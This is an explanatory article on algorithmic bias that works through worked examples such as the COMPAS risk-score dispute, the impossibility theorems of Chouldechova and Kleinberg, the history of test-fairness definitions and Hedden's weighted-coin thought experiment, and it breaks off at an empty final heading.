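# Algorithmic bias as a moral or a technical problem, and what makes an algorithm unfair

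## Automated scores and the meanings of "bias"

Algorithmic bias is the unequal treatment of people, usually along lines of race or sex, by computer systems that help make decisions about them. Courts, banks, employers, hospitals and welfare offices all use such systems. Scholars have written about the problem since at least the 1990s. It became widely known in 2016, when the news website ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly marked Black defendants as risky far more often than white ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, that controversy started much of the current literature.

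The literature has no settled definition of bias. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes", which includes both measurement error and racial discrimination. Engineers know how to work on inaccuracy but may not know how to work on injustice, and researchers disagree about how much of the problem would remain if the engineering were perfect.

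### Building a scoring system

A scoring system turns facts about a person into a number or a category that someone uses in a decision. Most of the systems in dispute make predictions, and their builders follow roughly the same steps.

A lender who wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay must first choose a target, the outcome that the system will predict. The target has to be something recorded in past files, such as "missed three payments in a row within two years", rather than "unreliable borrower". Next the lender collects past cases in which the outcome is known. Each case comes with features, the facts that the system will use as input, such as income, years in the same job and earlier late payments. A program then searches for the rule that best reproduces the known outcomes from the features. Developers call this fitting or training, and the rule may be a weighted sum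 of a few features or a neural network with millions of weights. The rule gives each new applicant a score, say 0.7. The lender sets a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and treats everyone at or above it as a bad risk. Somebody then acts on the result by refusing the loan or raising the interest rate.

A score of 0.7 is hard to call right or wrong about one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a score can be accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it turn out positive, even though the other three do not. Errors become visible only after a threshold turns each score into a yes or a no, and then only across many people.

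Suppose 20 people apply for loans, ten Greens and ten Blues. As a test, the lender scores all the applicants, lends to everyone regardless of their scores, and waits to see who repays.

| | Greens | Blues | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Default (base rate) | 5 (50%) | 3 (30%) | 8 (40%) |
| Score at or above the threshold | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Of these, default | 4 (67%) | 2 (67%) | 6 (67%) |
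| False positives | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| False negatives | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| False positive rate | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the target outcome occurs, here 50% for Greens and 30% for Blues. A false positive is a person the system marks as a bad risk but who repays. A false negative is a person the system passes as safe but who defaults. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by everyone who repaid, not by everyone with a high score. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by everyone who defaulted.

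Green and Blue stand in this example for a protected trait, such as race or sex, on which law or morality restricts differential treatment. The lender never told the system who was Green. Is the system biased against Greens? The lender can answer that a high score means the same thing in both groups, since two thirds of the people who get one default. A Green who would have repaid can answer that people like her had a 40% chance of being wrongly refused, compared with 14% for Blues who would have repaid. Both are reading the same table correctly, and the dispute over COMPAS has the same structure.

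The lender also has to choose where to set the threshold. If it raises the threshold, it rejects fewer borrowers who would repay but approves more who would default. The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse, and the lender can't learn that from records of past borrowers.

### A neutral rule that sorts by race

A rule can divide people by race without predicting anything. Stinson (2022) gives the example of alphabetical order in the philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm*. In the 2020/2021 school year, Toronto-area school boards assigned online pupils to virtual classrooms alphabetically by surname. The boards could not hire teachers fast enough, and classes at the end of the alphabet still had no teacher when the others began. Pupils whose surnames started with Z waited two extra weeks to start school, and the overwhelming majority of them were Chinese-Canadian.

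The only feature used was the surname, not race, but surnames are not spread evenly across racial groups. From US census data for 2000, Stinson calculated that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. These figures are American, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its effect in Toronto. The first letter of a surname can therefore act as a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected trait, and Stinson concludes that the boards' procedure "arguably" led to racial discrimination.

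Alphabetical sorting can also be harmless. Stinson once supervised an exam in the hall for the last alphabetical section of a very large mathematics course, where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. Sorting by surname had separated students by race as thoroughly as it had in Toronto. But the hall had the same lighting, paper and desks as the others, and nobody lost anything by sitting there. The sorting in Toronto did harm because it was used to ration something scarce.

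Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, examined grades that a large public university had recorded in Canvas, a system for managing courses. Work that instructors graded later in a sequence tended to receive lower marks and less polite comments. Canvas puts submissions in alphabetical order by default, and The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, reports that students with surnames from U to Z lose about 0.6 points out of 100. This is unfair by surname but not obviously by race, since U to Z includes Williams and Wilson as well as Zhang. Whether a neutral rule disadvantages a racial group depends on who is in the positions it penalizes.

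### Systematic error and unfair discrimination

Statisticians use "bias" without any moral meaning. An estimate is biased if its errors lean one way, so that they don't cancel out over many repetitions of the procedure. The bias of an estimate θ̂ of a true value θ is E[θ̂] − θ, where E stands for the average over repetitions. Stinson imagines a survey whose organisers pin the sign-up sheet near the top of a notice board. Tall people sign up more often, so an estimate of average height based on the volunteers will tend to be too high. This treats nobody unjustly, and the organisers can correct it by recruiting shorter people.

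Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), the founding paper on the subject, called the other sense of the word "bias of moral import". The phrase refers to unfair discrimination, in which a system denies someone a good or assigns someone a bad outcome "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". The Toronto classrooms are a clear example because they involved no statistical bias. The boards estimated nothing, and they put every pupil in the correct alphabetical place. The data contained no error to repair, and Stinson remarks that repairing the data would have meant giving the children new surnames.

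Often, though, a systematic error causes the unfairness. Stinson gives the example of pulse oximeters, the clip-on devices that measure oxygen in the blood. Their makers calibrated them for lighter skin, so they are less accurate on dark skin and often miss dangerously low oxygen levels. Records of criminal convictions are a subtler case. Even a file that contains every convicted person is a skewed sample of the people who commit crimes, because police officers choose whom to stop and courts choose whom to believe. Prejudice may well have produced this statistical skew.

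Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted morally significant bias by its source. Preexisting bias exists before the system, either in society at large or in the people who design the software, who may be unaware of it. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, such as a screen too small to show all the options, a misused random-number generator, or a crude formal version of a vague idea. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, typically because the users differ from those the designers had in mind, as when a machine gives written instructions to people who cannot read. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) applies the scheme to machine learning and draws attention to feedback. A system that keeps adjusting to the clicks and other responses it receives can amplify an initially small bias.

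The three categories are still in general use, but real cases do not always fit them. Stinson applies them to Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected potholes during car journeys and reported them so that a city could repair them. Wealthier districts had more smartphones and so reported more potholes. One could blame an existing inequality, a design that relied on certain phones, or a mismatch between the expected users and the actual ones. Stinson finds it hard to say which, and no fact about the app seems likely to settle the question.

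### The technical view and the moral view

The dispute briefly reached a wider public in January 2019, when Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, newly elected to the US House of Representatives, spoke with the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates at a Martin Luther King Day event. She said that facial recognition technologies "always have these racial inequities that get translated", because people make the algorithms and build their own assumptions into them. She added that "if you don't fix the bias, then you're just automating the bias". Breaker's *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Is Absolutely Right About Racist Algorithms* quotes both remarks and a response on Twitter from Ryan Saavedra of the conservative Daily Wire, who wrote that she "claims that algorithms, which are driven by math, are racist."

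Saavedra's sentence implies that no algorithm can be racist because algorithms are mathematics and mathematics has no opinion about race. That is correct if "algorithm" means a piece of pure mathematics and "racist" describes an attitude, and nobody of note has denied it. The philosopher Brian Hedden, who sided with Ocasio-Cortez in a 2020 guest post, grants that algorithms have no feelings of prejudice but replies that they can be biased in other ways. The Toronto case is similar, because the alphabet had no feelings about Chinese-Canadians.

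Ocasio-Cortez's word "fix" makes bias sound like a defect, and many of her defenders took it that way. On this technical view, bias is a fault in the data or the model, and better engineering can remove it. *Ocasio-Cortez is right, algorithms are biased — but we can make them fairer*, an opinion piece in The Hill, is one example. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, gave a strict version of this view in 2020 when he wrote that machine learning systems "are biased when data is biased", a claim that other researchers dispute.

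There are good reasons to treat bias as a technical problem. Engineers can reweight the past cases before training, add a fairness constraint to what the program optimises during training, or move thresholds afterwards. They can also test whether a disparity is real. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, shows that standard audits of small groups often flag differences that are only noise, and replaces them with statistical tests that account for group size. The gap between the Greens' 2 in 5 and the Blues' 1 in 7 could be such a case, since chance alone would often produce a difference that large among so few people. Human judges and loan officers have biases too, and engineers can't correct those by reweighting past cases. Bush (2019), in *Of course algorithms are racist. They're made by people*, thought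 the more interesting question was whether algorithms are better than their creators.

The moral view starts from the meaning of "bias". Neuman (2026) writes in *Justice After Identity* that a judgment of bias "presupposes a normative baseline". Someone who calls a distribution biased must have in mind how it ought to have looked, and the data do not supply that. Whether the lender treated the 20 borrowers fairly therefore depends on what fairness requires. If it requires one threshold for everyone, the lender has done nothing wrong. If it requires refusing equal shares of each group, the lender fails, because six Greens and three Blues are above the threshold. If it requires that people who would repay run the same risk of refusal whatever their group, the lender also fails, but the remedy is different. If fairness includes making up for past wrongs, the table can't help without an explanation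 of why more Greens default. More data would make each percentage more precise but would not settle which standard is right.

Defenders of the technical view can accept all of this. Ferrara writes that the era of "assumed neutrality has irrevocably ended", and a careful engineer can offer to build to whichever standard others choose. But the engineering also involves moral choices. One of Ferrara's methods tests whether a ranking still depends on a protected trait once the auditor has allowed for legitimate, task-relevant features. Somebody must first decide which features are legitimate. Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias*, argues that proxies pose a problem of this kind, since discouraging a system from relying on them can reduce its accuracy, and that the problem "admits of no purely algorithmic solution."

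Engineering is still useful if the moral view is right. Everyone agrees that an oximeter should work on dark skin, and once people agree on the standard, only calibration remains. The two views differ on whether correcting the data and the model should resolve every complaint. The technical view implies that it should, while the moral view implies that in some cases people will still have a complaint about a system with nothing statistically wrong with it.

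To test this against real systems, it helps to ask separately where the disparity arises, whether it is unfair, and who is wronged or responsible. Stinson insists on separating the first question from blame, because finding a fault in a dataset does not establish whether the people who gathered it behaved badly. For example, when the pandemic cancelled Britain's final school examinations in 2020, the authorities used a model to adjust the grades that teachers had given. If a school had never produced a top grade, the model could not award one to any of its pupils, however good. Stinson places the fault in the model, which tied each pupil closely to the school's history. The training data were not at fault, on this analysis, because they included every school's past results, and examination results are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. The model was unfair because a grade is supposed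 to reflect the pupil's own achievement. How far its designers were to blame depends on what they foresaw or should have foreseen.

The answers are less clear in Toronto. A sorting rule and a shortage of teachers together caused the delay, and neither would have caused it alone. Stinson leaves open whether the boards were negligent, since it is hard to say whether they should have foreseen the result. It is also unclear who was wronged. A white pupil called Zimmerman would have waited the same two weeks as a classmate called Zhang. If the wrong was the lost schooling, both suffered it equally. If it was racial discrimination, Zhang has a grievance that Zimmerman lacks, although the boards treated them the same way.

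## COMPAS: unequal error rates in criminal risk scores

Unlike the Toronto school boards' sorting, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) makes predictions that can later be checked, in this case against arrest records. It is sold by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive at the jail. The software rates them from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new offence, and separately for the risks of violence and of failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

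Race is not an input, but outsiders know less about what the inputs are. ProPublica counted 137 questions, some answered by the defendant and others filled in by staff from criminal records. It reported that Northpointe would not disclose its calculations, though the company did say that they include education and employment. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant later objected that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score.

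### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published with the news story in May 2016, explains how the reporters tested the scores. They used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then searched the county's criminal records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked a sample of 400 cases and found errors in just under 4%. The reporters counted a person as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe had written in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low ones.

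That left 7,214 people for the comparison of errors, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher-risk score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Higher-risk score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
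| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

ProPublica's accusation of bias rests on two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score, meaning medium or high. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. When the reporters counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew, so grouping medium with high did not create the gap.

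The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly calculates the false positive rate by dividing the false positives by everyone labeled higher-risk, instead of by everyone who did not reoffend. That calculation gives the share of higher-risk labels that turned out wrong, which was 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so white defendants, rather than Black defendants, appear to have the higher false positive rate.

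The reporters also ran a regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other recorded ways. Among defendants with the same age group, sex, criminal history, severity of charge and record of later reoffending, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score. This is weaker evidence than the counts because the regression left out education and employment, which COMPAS apparently uses, so it can't show whether the remaining gap comes from race or from those factors.

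### Northpointe's defence

Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company's main argument was predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk label meant roughly the same thing whoever received it. Of the defendants given that label, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so if anything it was wrong slightly more often about white people. Northpointe added that ProPublica's error rates are useless to a practitioner. A false positive rate describes people who did not reoffend, and a judge at a bail hearing cannot identify those people in advance. The judge needs to know how likely a person with a given score is to reoffend.

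This is a good account of what a judge needs from a score. It doesn't show that error rates are useless for reviewing the system two years later, once the outcomes are recorded, which is what ProPublica was doing.

The company also claimed "accuracy equity", meaning that COMPAS ranks defendants equally well in both groups. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Ties count half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) reports AUCs of 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants in ProPublica's data, a difference well within chance. But each figure compares people only with others of their own race, so equal AUCs are compatible with a large gap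 in false positives. If the software added one point to every Black defendant's score, and nobody hit the ceiling of 10, the AUC for Black defendants would stay at 0.70 while many more of them crossed the threshold.

Flores and colleagues, three criminal justice researchers independent of Northpointe, made a stronger argument. They pointed out that ProPublica had ignored the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, which already define predictive bias. Under that definition, a test is unbiased if a given score corresponds to the same average outcome in each group. They fitted regressions to data on 5,278 Black and white defendants and found that once the model included the COMPAS score, race did not significantly improve the prediction of a new arrest. Among defendants with low scores, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53% and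 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores. These differences suggest that the score slightly understates Black defendants' risk of rearrest.

Some of their other objections do less to defend COMPAS. Northpointe had developed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial, and Flores and colleagues thought this alone discredited ProPublica's study. But Broward County was using the scale on people awaiting trial, so the objection applies at least as much to the county. Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had reduced a three-level score to two levels, but when they recalculated the error rates with both possible cuts, the gap remained. The false positive rates were 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants with medium and high scores combined, and 14% and 5% with high scores alone.

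ProPublica answered the company point by point. It used likelihood ratios to respond to the complaint that it had ignored the difference in base rates. A likelihood ratio is the share of reoffenders who got a higher-risk score divided by the share of non-reoffenders who got one. It was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. The ratio measures how far a higher score should shift the estimated chance of reoffending from the base rate. The shift is larger for white defendants, but it starts from a lower base rate. White defendants' overall odds of reoffending were 0.65 to 1, and multiplying by 2.23 gives about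 1.45 to 1, or 59%. Black defendants' odds were 1.06 to 1, and multiplying by 1.61 gives about 1.7 to 1, or 63%.

Predictive parity failed between men and women in the same data, though few people discussed it. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with high scores. A judge who assumed that a high score meant the same risk for both sexes would have overestimated the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it. So by the company's own standard the scores were unfair to women, and the remedy was to take sex into account.

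### The criteria written out

In October 2016, a group of researchers wrote in The Washington Post that both sides had their facts right and that a score can't be fair in both ways at once. Seeing why requires exact definitions of the criteria. Let Y = 1 if a person reoffends and Y = 0 if not. Let S be the score, and let Ŷ = 1 if the score is at or above the threshold. P is the probability, or share of people, within one group.

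| Criterion | Condition | COMPAS in Broward County |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | P(Y = 1 given S = s) = s in every group | Does not apply directly |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1) is equal across groups | Roughly met |
| Equal false positive rates | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0) is equal across groups | Not met |
| Equal false negative rates | P(Ŷ = 0 given Y = 1) is equal across groups | Not met |
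| Equalized odds | Both error rates are equal across groups | Not met |
| Statistical parity | P(Ŷ = 1) is equal across groups | Not met (58.8% and 34.8%) |

A COMPAS score of 7 is a rank, not a claim that 70% of people with that score will reoffend, so calibration within groups does not apply directly. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) uses a weaker condition, that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group, and finds that COMPAS approximately meets it. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If everyone above the threshold scores 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other, the predictive values are 60% and 90%, even when every score is exactly right.

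Chouldechova sets statistical parity aside as hard to justify for predictions of crime. An employer might have reasons to hire equal shares of two groups, but it is much less clear why a court should label equal shares of them dangerous.

### Why no imperfect score can meet them all

Chouldechova's main result follows from counting the same people in two ways. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of these, pN reoffend, and the system catches all but the false negatives, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives, where FNR is the false negative rate. The other (1 − p)N people do not reoffend, and the system wrongly marks (1 − p)N × FPR of them, where FPR is the false positive rate. Now look only at people with the higher-risk label. If PPV is the positive predictive value, a share PPV of them are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives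 for each true positive. Therefore

(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Broward County's figures necessarily fit the formula. For Black defendants, the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, and their product is 0.448. For white defendants, the factors are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, and their product is 0.235.

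If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are identical and the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ. For example, with a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35 for both groups, the base rates in ProPublica's data give a false positive rate of about 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. A system with exact predictive parity and equal false negative rates can therefore produce most of the gap that ProPublica reported, even if nobody put prejudice into the formula.

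An engineer can choose which measure stays unequal between the groups. One option is to keep the predictive values equal and equalize the false positive rates, which leaves the false negative rates unequal. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one this way would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Another option is to equalize the false negative rates and accept the gap in false positive rates. A third, which Chouldechova thinks may sometimes be the best, is to give up predictive parity, for example by setting a different threshold for each group.

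Giving up predictive parity also has a drawback. If a tool had COMPAS's overall error rates, 32% false positives and 37% false negatives, for Black and white defendants alike, a higher-risk label would mean a 67% chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and a 56% chance for a white one. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same label differently depending on race, which the critics of COMPAS did not want.

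The gap in false positives matters because a higher-risk label may lead to a harsher punishment. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives a longer penalty to everyone labelled higher-risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added a year in jail, the Black defendants among them would serve about two and a half months more on average than the white defendants. Differences in criminal record don't fully explain the gap in false positives. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for white people, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the level of the charge.

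Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that dropping thresholds and giving judges the raw probabilities does not avoid the problem. They required calibration within groups and two balance conditions: people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not.

Their proof is short. Take one group with base rate p. Calibration means that of ten people with a score of 0.7, seven reoffend. Their ten scores add up to 7, which is also the number of reoffenders among them. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to its number of reoffenders, and the group's average score is p. Now let x be the average score of those who reoffend and y the average score of those who do not. Since a share p of the group reoffends,

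px + (1 − p)y = p, and so y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. Unless x is 1, p / (1 − p) must then also be the same, so the base rates are equal. If x is 1, y is 0, so every reoffender scores 1, everyone else scores 0, and the prediction is perfect. With ProPublica's base rates, if reoffenders of both races averaged 0.6, the average for those who did not reoffend would have to be 0.42 for Black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants.

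The argument applies however the scores are produced, whether or not a formula includes race, and even if a judge estimates the probabilities by instinct. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. The equation also rules out equal average scores for the two groups, because calibration requires each group's average score to equal its own base rate.

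This is a serious difficulty for the technical view of bias. More data and better models can reduce the errors in both groups, but as long as base rates differ and some errors remain, the scores will fail at least one criterion, and someone can complain that they are unfair. The theorems do not establish that the complaint is just, because whether fairness requires any of these equalities is a question for moral philosophy. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, object that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

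### The same dispute over school and job tests

Psychologists had debated much of this half a century earlier. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the history from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed racial discrimination in employment and in federally funded education. People immediately asked whether admissions and hiring tests violated the new law, and researchers began defining what made a test biased.

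Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, gave the first quantitative answer. She defined a test as biased against a group if predictions based on it are consistently too low for members of that group. For the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the American college entrance examination, she compared Black and white students' scores with their later grades at three integrated colleges. At two colleges in the east, one prediction line fitted both groups. At one in the southwest, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they later earned, so any bias favoured them. Flores and colleagues used essentially the same definition on COMPAS fifty years later, when they checked whether a single line relating scores to arrests fitted both races.

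Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test can satisfy Cleary's standard and still unfairly exclude members of a group, because an imperfect test misses some capable people and misses them at different rates when the groups' base rates differ. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. In Broward County, COMPAS marked 2,174 Black defendants as higher-risk, and 1,901 Black defendants reoffended, a ratio of 1.14. It marked 854 white defendants as higher-risk, and 966 white defendants reoffended, a ratio of 0.88. By Thorndike's standard, COMPAS predicted too much reoffending by Black defendants and too little by white defendants, although its labels were about equally reliable for both groups.

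In the same year Richard Darlington expressed the rival definitions in one notation. He asked how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership before the test is unfair, where a correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Let *a* be the correlation between group and later performance, and *r* the correlation between the test and later performance. With normally distributed scores, Cleary's definition allows a correlation of *a*/*r* between group and test, and Thorndike's allows a correlation of *a*. Darlington's own third definition, which requires that group make no difference to test scores among people who perform equally well, allows *a* × *r*. A fourth allows no correlation. If *a* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5, the permitted correlations are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

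The first three figures agree only if the test predicts perfectly (r is 1) or the groups perform equally (a is 0). Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions in 2016. Cleary's formula, a/r, also has the odd consequence that the worse a test predicts, the more strongly it may correlate with race and still count as fair.

In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed another criterion, that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Computer scientists reintroduced it in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". Robert Linn described predictive parity, also in 1973, without endorsing it. *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973) explained four competing models in nontechnical language. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added what is now called equalized odds in 1976, but rejected it, partly because they believed that it required equal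 base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this was a mistake. Equalized odds is possible with unequal base rates if one gives up predictive parity, as in the example with 67% and 56%.

Then the research more or less stopped. Petersen and Novick had argued that institutions should decide openly how much they valued equal opportunity and then choose the selection rule that best served their values. Thorndike and Linn also came to think that each formula contained a value judgment that mathematics could not supply. Darlington considered a compromise between definitions but warned that it "may end up satisfying nobody". Looking back in 2001, Cole wrote that "there were no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness."

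In 1981 the United States Employment Service began reporting each applicant's score as a rank within their own ethnic group. This practice, known as "race-norming", resembles the separate thresholds that Chouldechova considers. It became bitterly controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

Test designers did keep a more modest technique, which looks for single questions that people of equal ability answer differently depending on their group. Hutchinson and Mitchell know of no equivalent in machine learning, and suggest one. For loans, an auditor could take people with the same predicted chance of repaying and compare incomes across groups. This could help find the source of a disparity, which none of the criteria in the table above can do.

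### Errors and gaps in the arrest records

Everyone in the COMPAS dispute worked from ProPublica's file, which contained a mistake that neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed. The reporters stopped collecting records at the start of April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have had two full years of follow-up. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had correctly dropped the people scored after that date who did not reoffend, but had kept the 998 who did. Removing them lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

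The correction barely changes ProPublica's main finding. Barenstein removed only people who had reoffended, so the false positive rates stay at 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. The false negative rates change only slightly, to 27.9% and 48.8%, because the removed reoffenders had roughly the same spread of scores as the rest. The base rates fall to 43% and 30%, and the predictive values fall with them, to 55% and 49%. This somewhat weakens Northpointe's defence, since the gap between the predictive values grows from four points to six and about half of all higher-risk labels are wrong.

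There is no similar correction for crimes that police never solved. COMPAS is supposed to estimate whether someone will offend again, but the records show only whether police arrested them. Chouldechova cites FBI figures from 2015, in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people listed in the table as "did not reoffend" therefore probably committed another crime.

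If police caught offenders of both races at the same rate, the recorded base rates would both fall below the true ones in the same proportion. If they did not, comparing the recorded rates is unreliable. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, and police arrest 80% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40% and 30%, although the true rates are equal. A score that is perfectly calibrated to arrests will then rate the more heavily policed group as more dangerous. A test of predictive parity will not detect the problem, because it checks the score against the same arrests the score is meant to predict. Flores and colleagues wrote that the racial difference in rearrest rates describes "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias". But a defendant who gets a higher score because of how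 police work in her neighbourhood has a grievance whether or not the assessment is at fault.

The Broward data can't show how much of the difference in base rates comes from policing. The violence scores offer a partial check, since police solve violent crimes more often than property crimes, so arrests should miss fewer of them. The gap in errors is just as wide for these scores. Among defendants with no new arrest for violence, 38% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Unsolved crime is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, although police may not solve violent crimes equally often for both groups.

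## The coin-flip thought experiment: does fairness require any statistical equality?

Each side in the COMPAS dispute defended a statistical equality that was incompatible with the other side's. Many researchers concluded from the impossibility results that every imperfect score is unfair to somebody. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, instead defends the view that fairness does not require all of these equalities, and asks which of them, if any, a fair algorithm must satisfy.

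Every fair system must meet a necessary condition of fairness, so a single fair system that fails a condition shows that it is not necessary. COMPAS can't serve as this counterexample because people disagree about whether it is fair. Hedden instead invents a case so simple that he expects nobody to disagree about its fairness. He is concerned specifically with being unfair to a person because of a group they belong to. An interviewer who rejects someone for poor eye contact may be unfair to that person without being unfair in this sense.

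### Forty people with weighted coins

Forty people each draw a weighted coin at random. Each coin is labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. A second random draw assigns each person to room A or room B. An algorithm must predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

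Room A happens to get 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B gets 10 people with 0.6 coins and 10 with 0.4 coins. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled. In room A, nine of the 0.75 coins and one of the 0.125 coins land heads. In room B, six of the 0.6 coins and four of the 0.4 coins do. The base rate is therefore 10 out of 20 in both rooms. Hedden checks eleven equalities that researchers have proposed as requirements of fairness.

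| What should be equal | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heads at each score (calibration within groups) | Equals the score | Equals the score |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
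| Negative predictive value (share of tails predictions that are right) | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads (statistical parity) | 60% | 50% |
| Number predicted heads divided by number who land heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Calibration holds because a coin labelled 0.6 has the same chance of landing heads in any room. The other ten equalities fail. Yet Hedden sees nothing unfair, and certainly nothing unfair to anyone for being in room B, because the algorithm uses the only relevant fact and the room assignments were random. If the algorithm is perfectly fair, failing those ten tests is not even a small unfairness outweighed by something else. Hedden concludes that, of the eleven criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary.

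A fair algorithm need not meet all the criteria, even when base rates are equal. The equal base rates make this result more surprising, because most writers on COMPAS traced the conflict between criteria to the different rearrest rates of Black and white defendants.

### Clear cases and close calls

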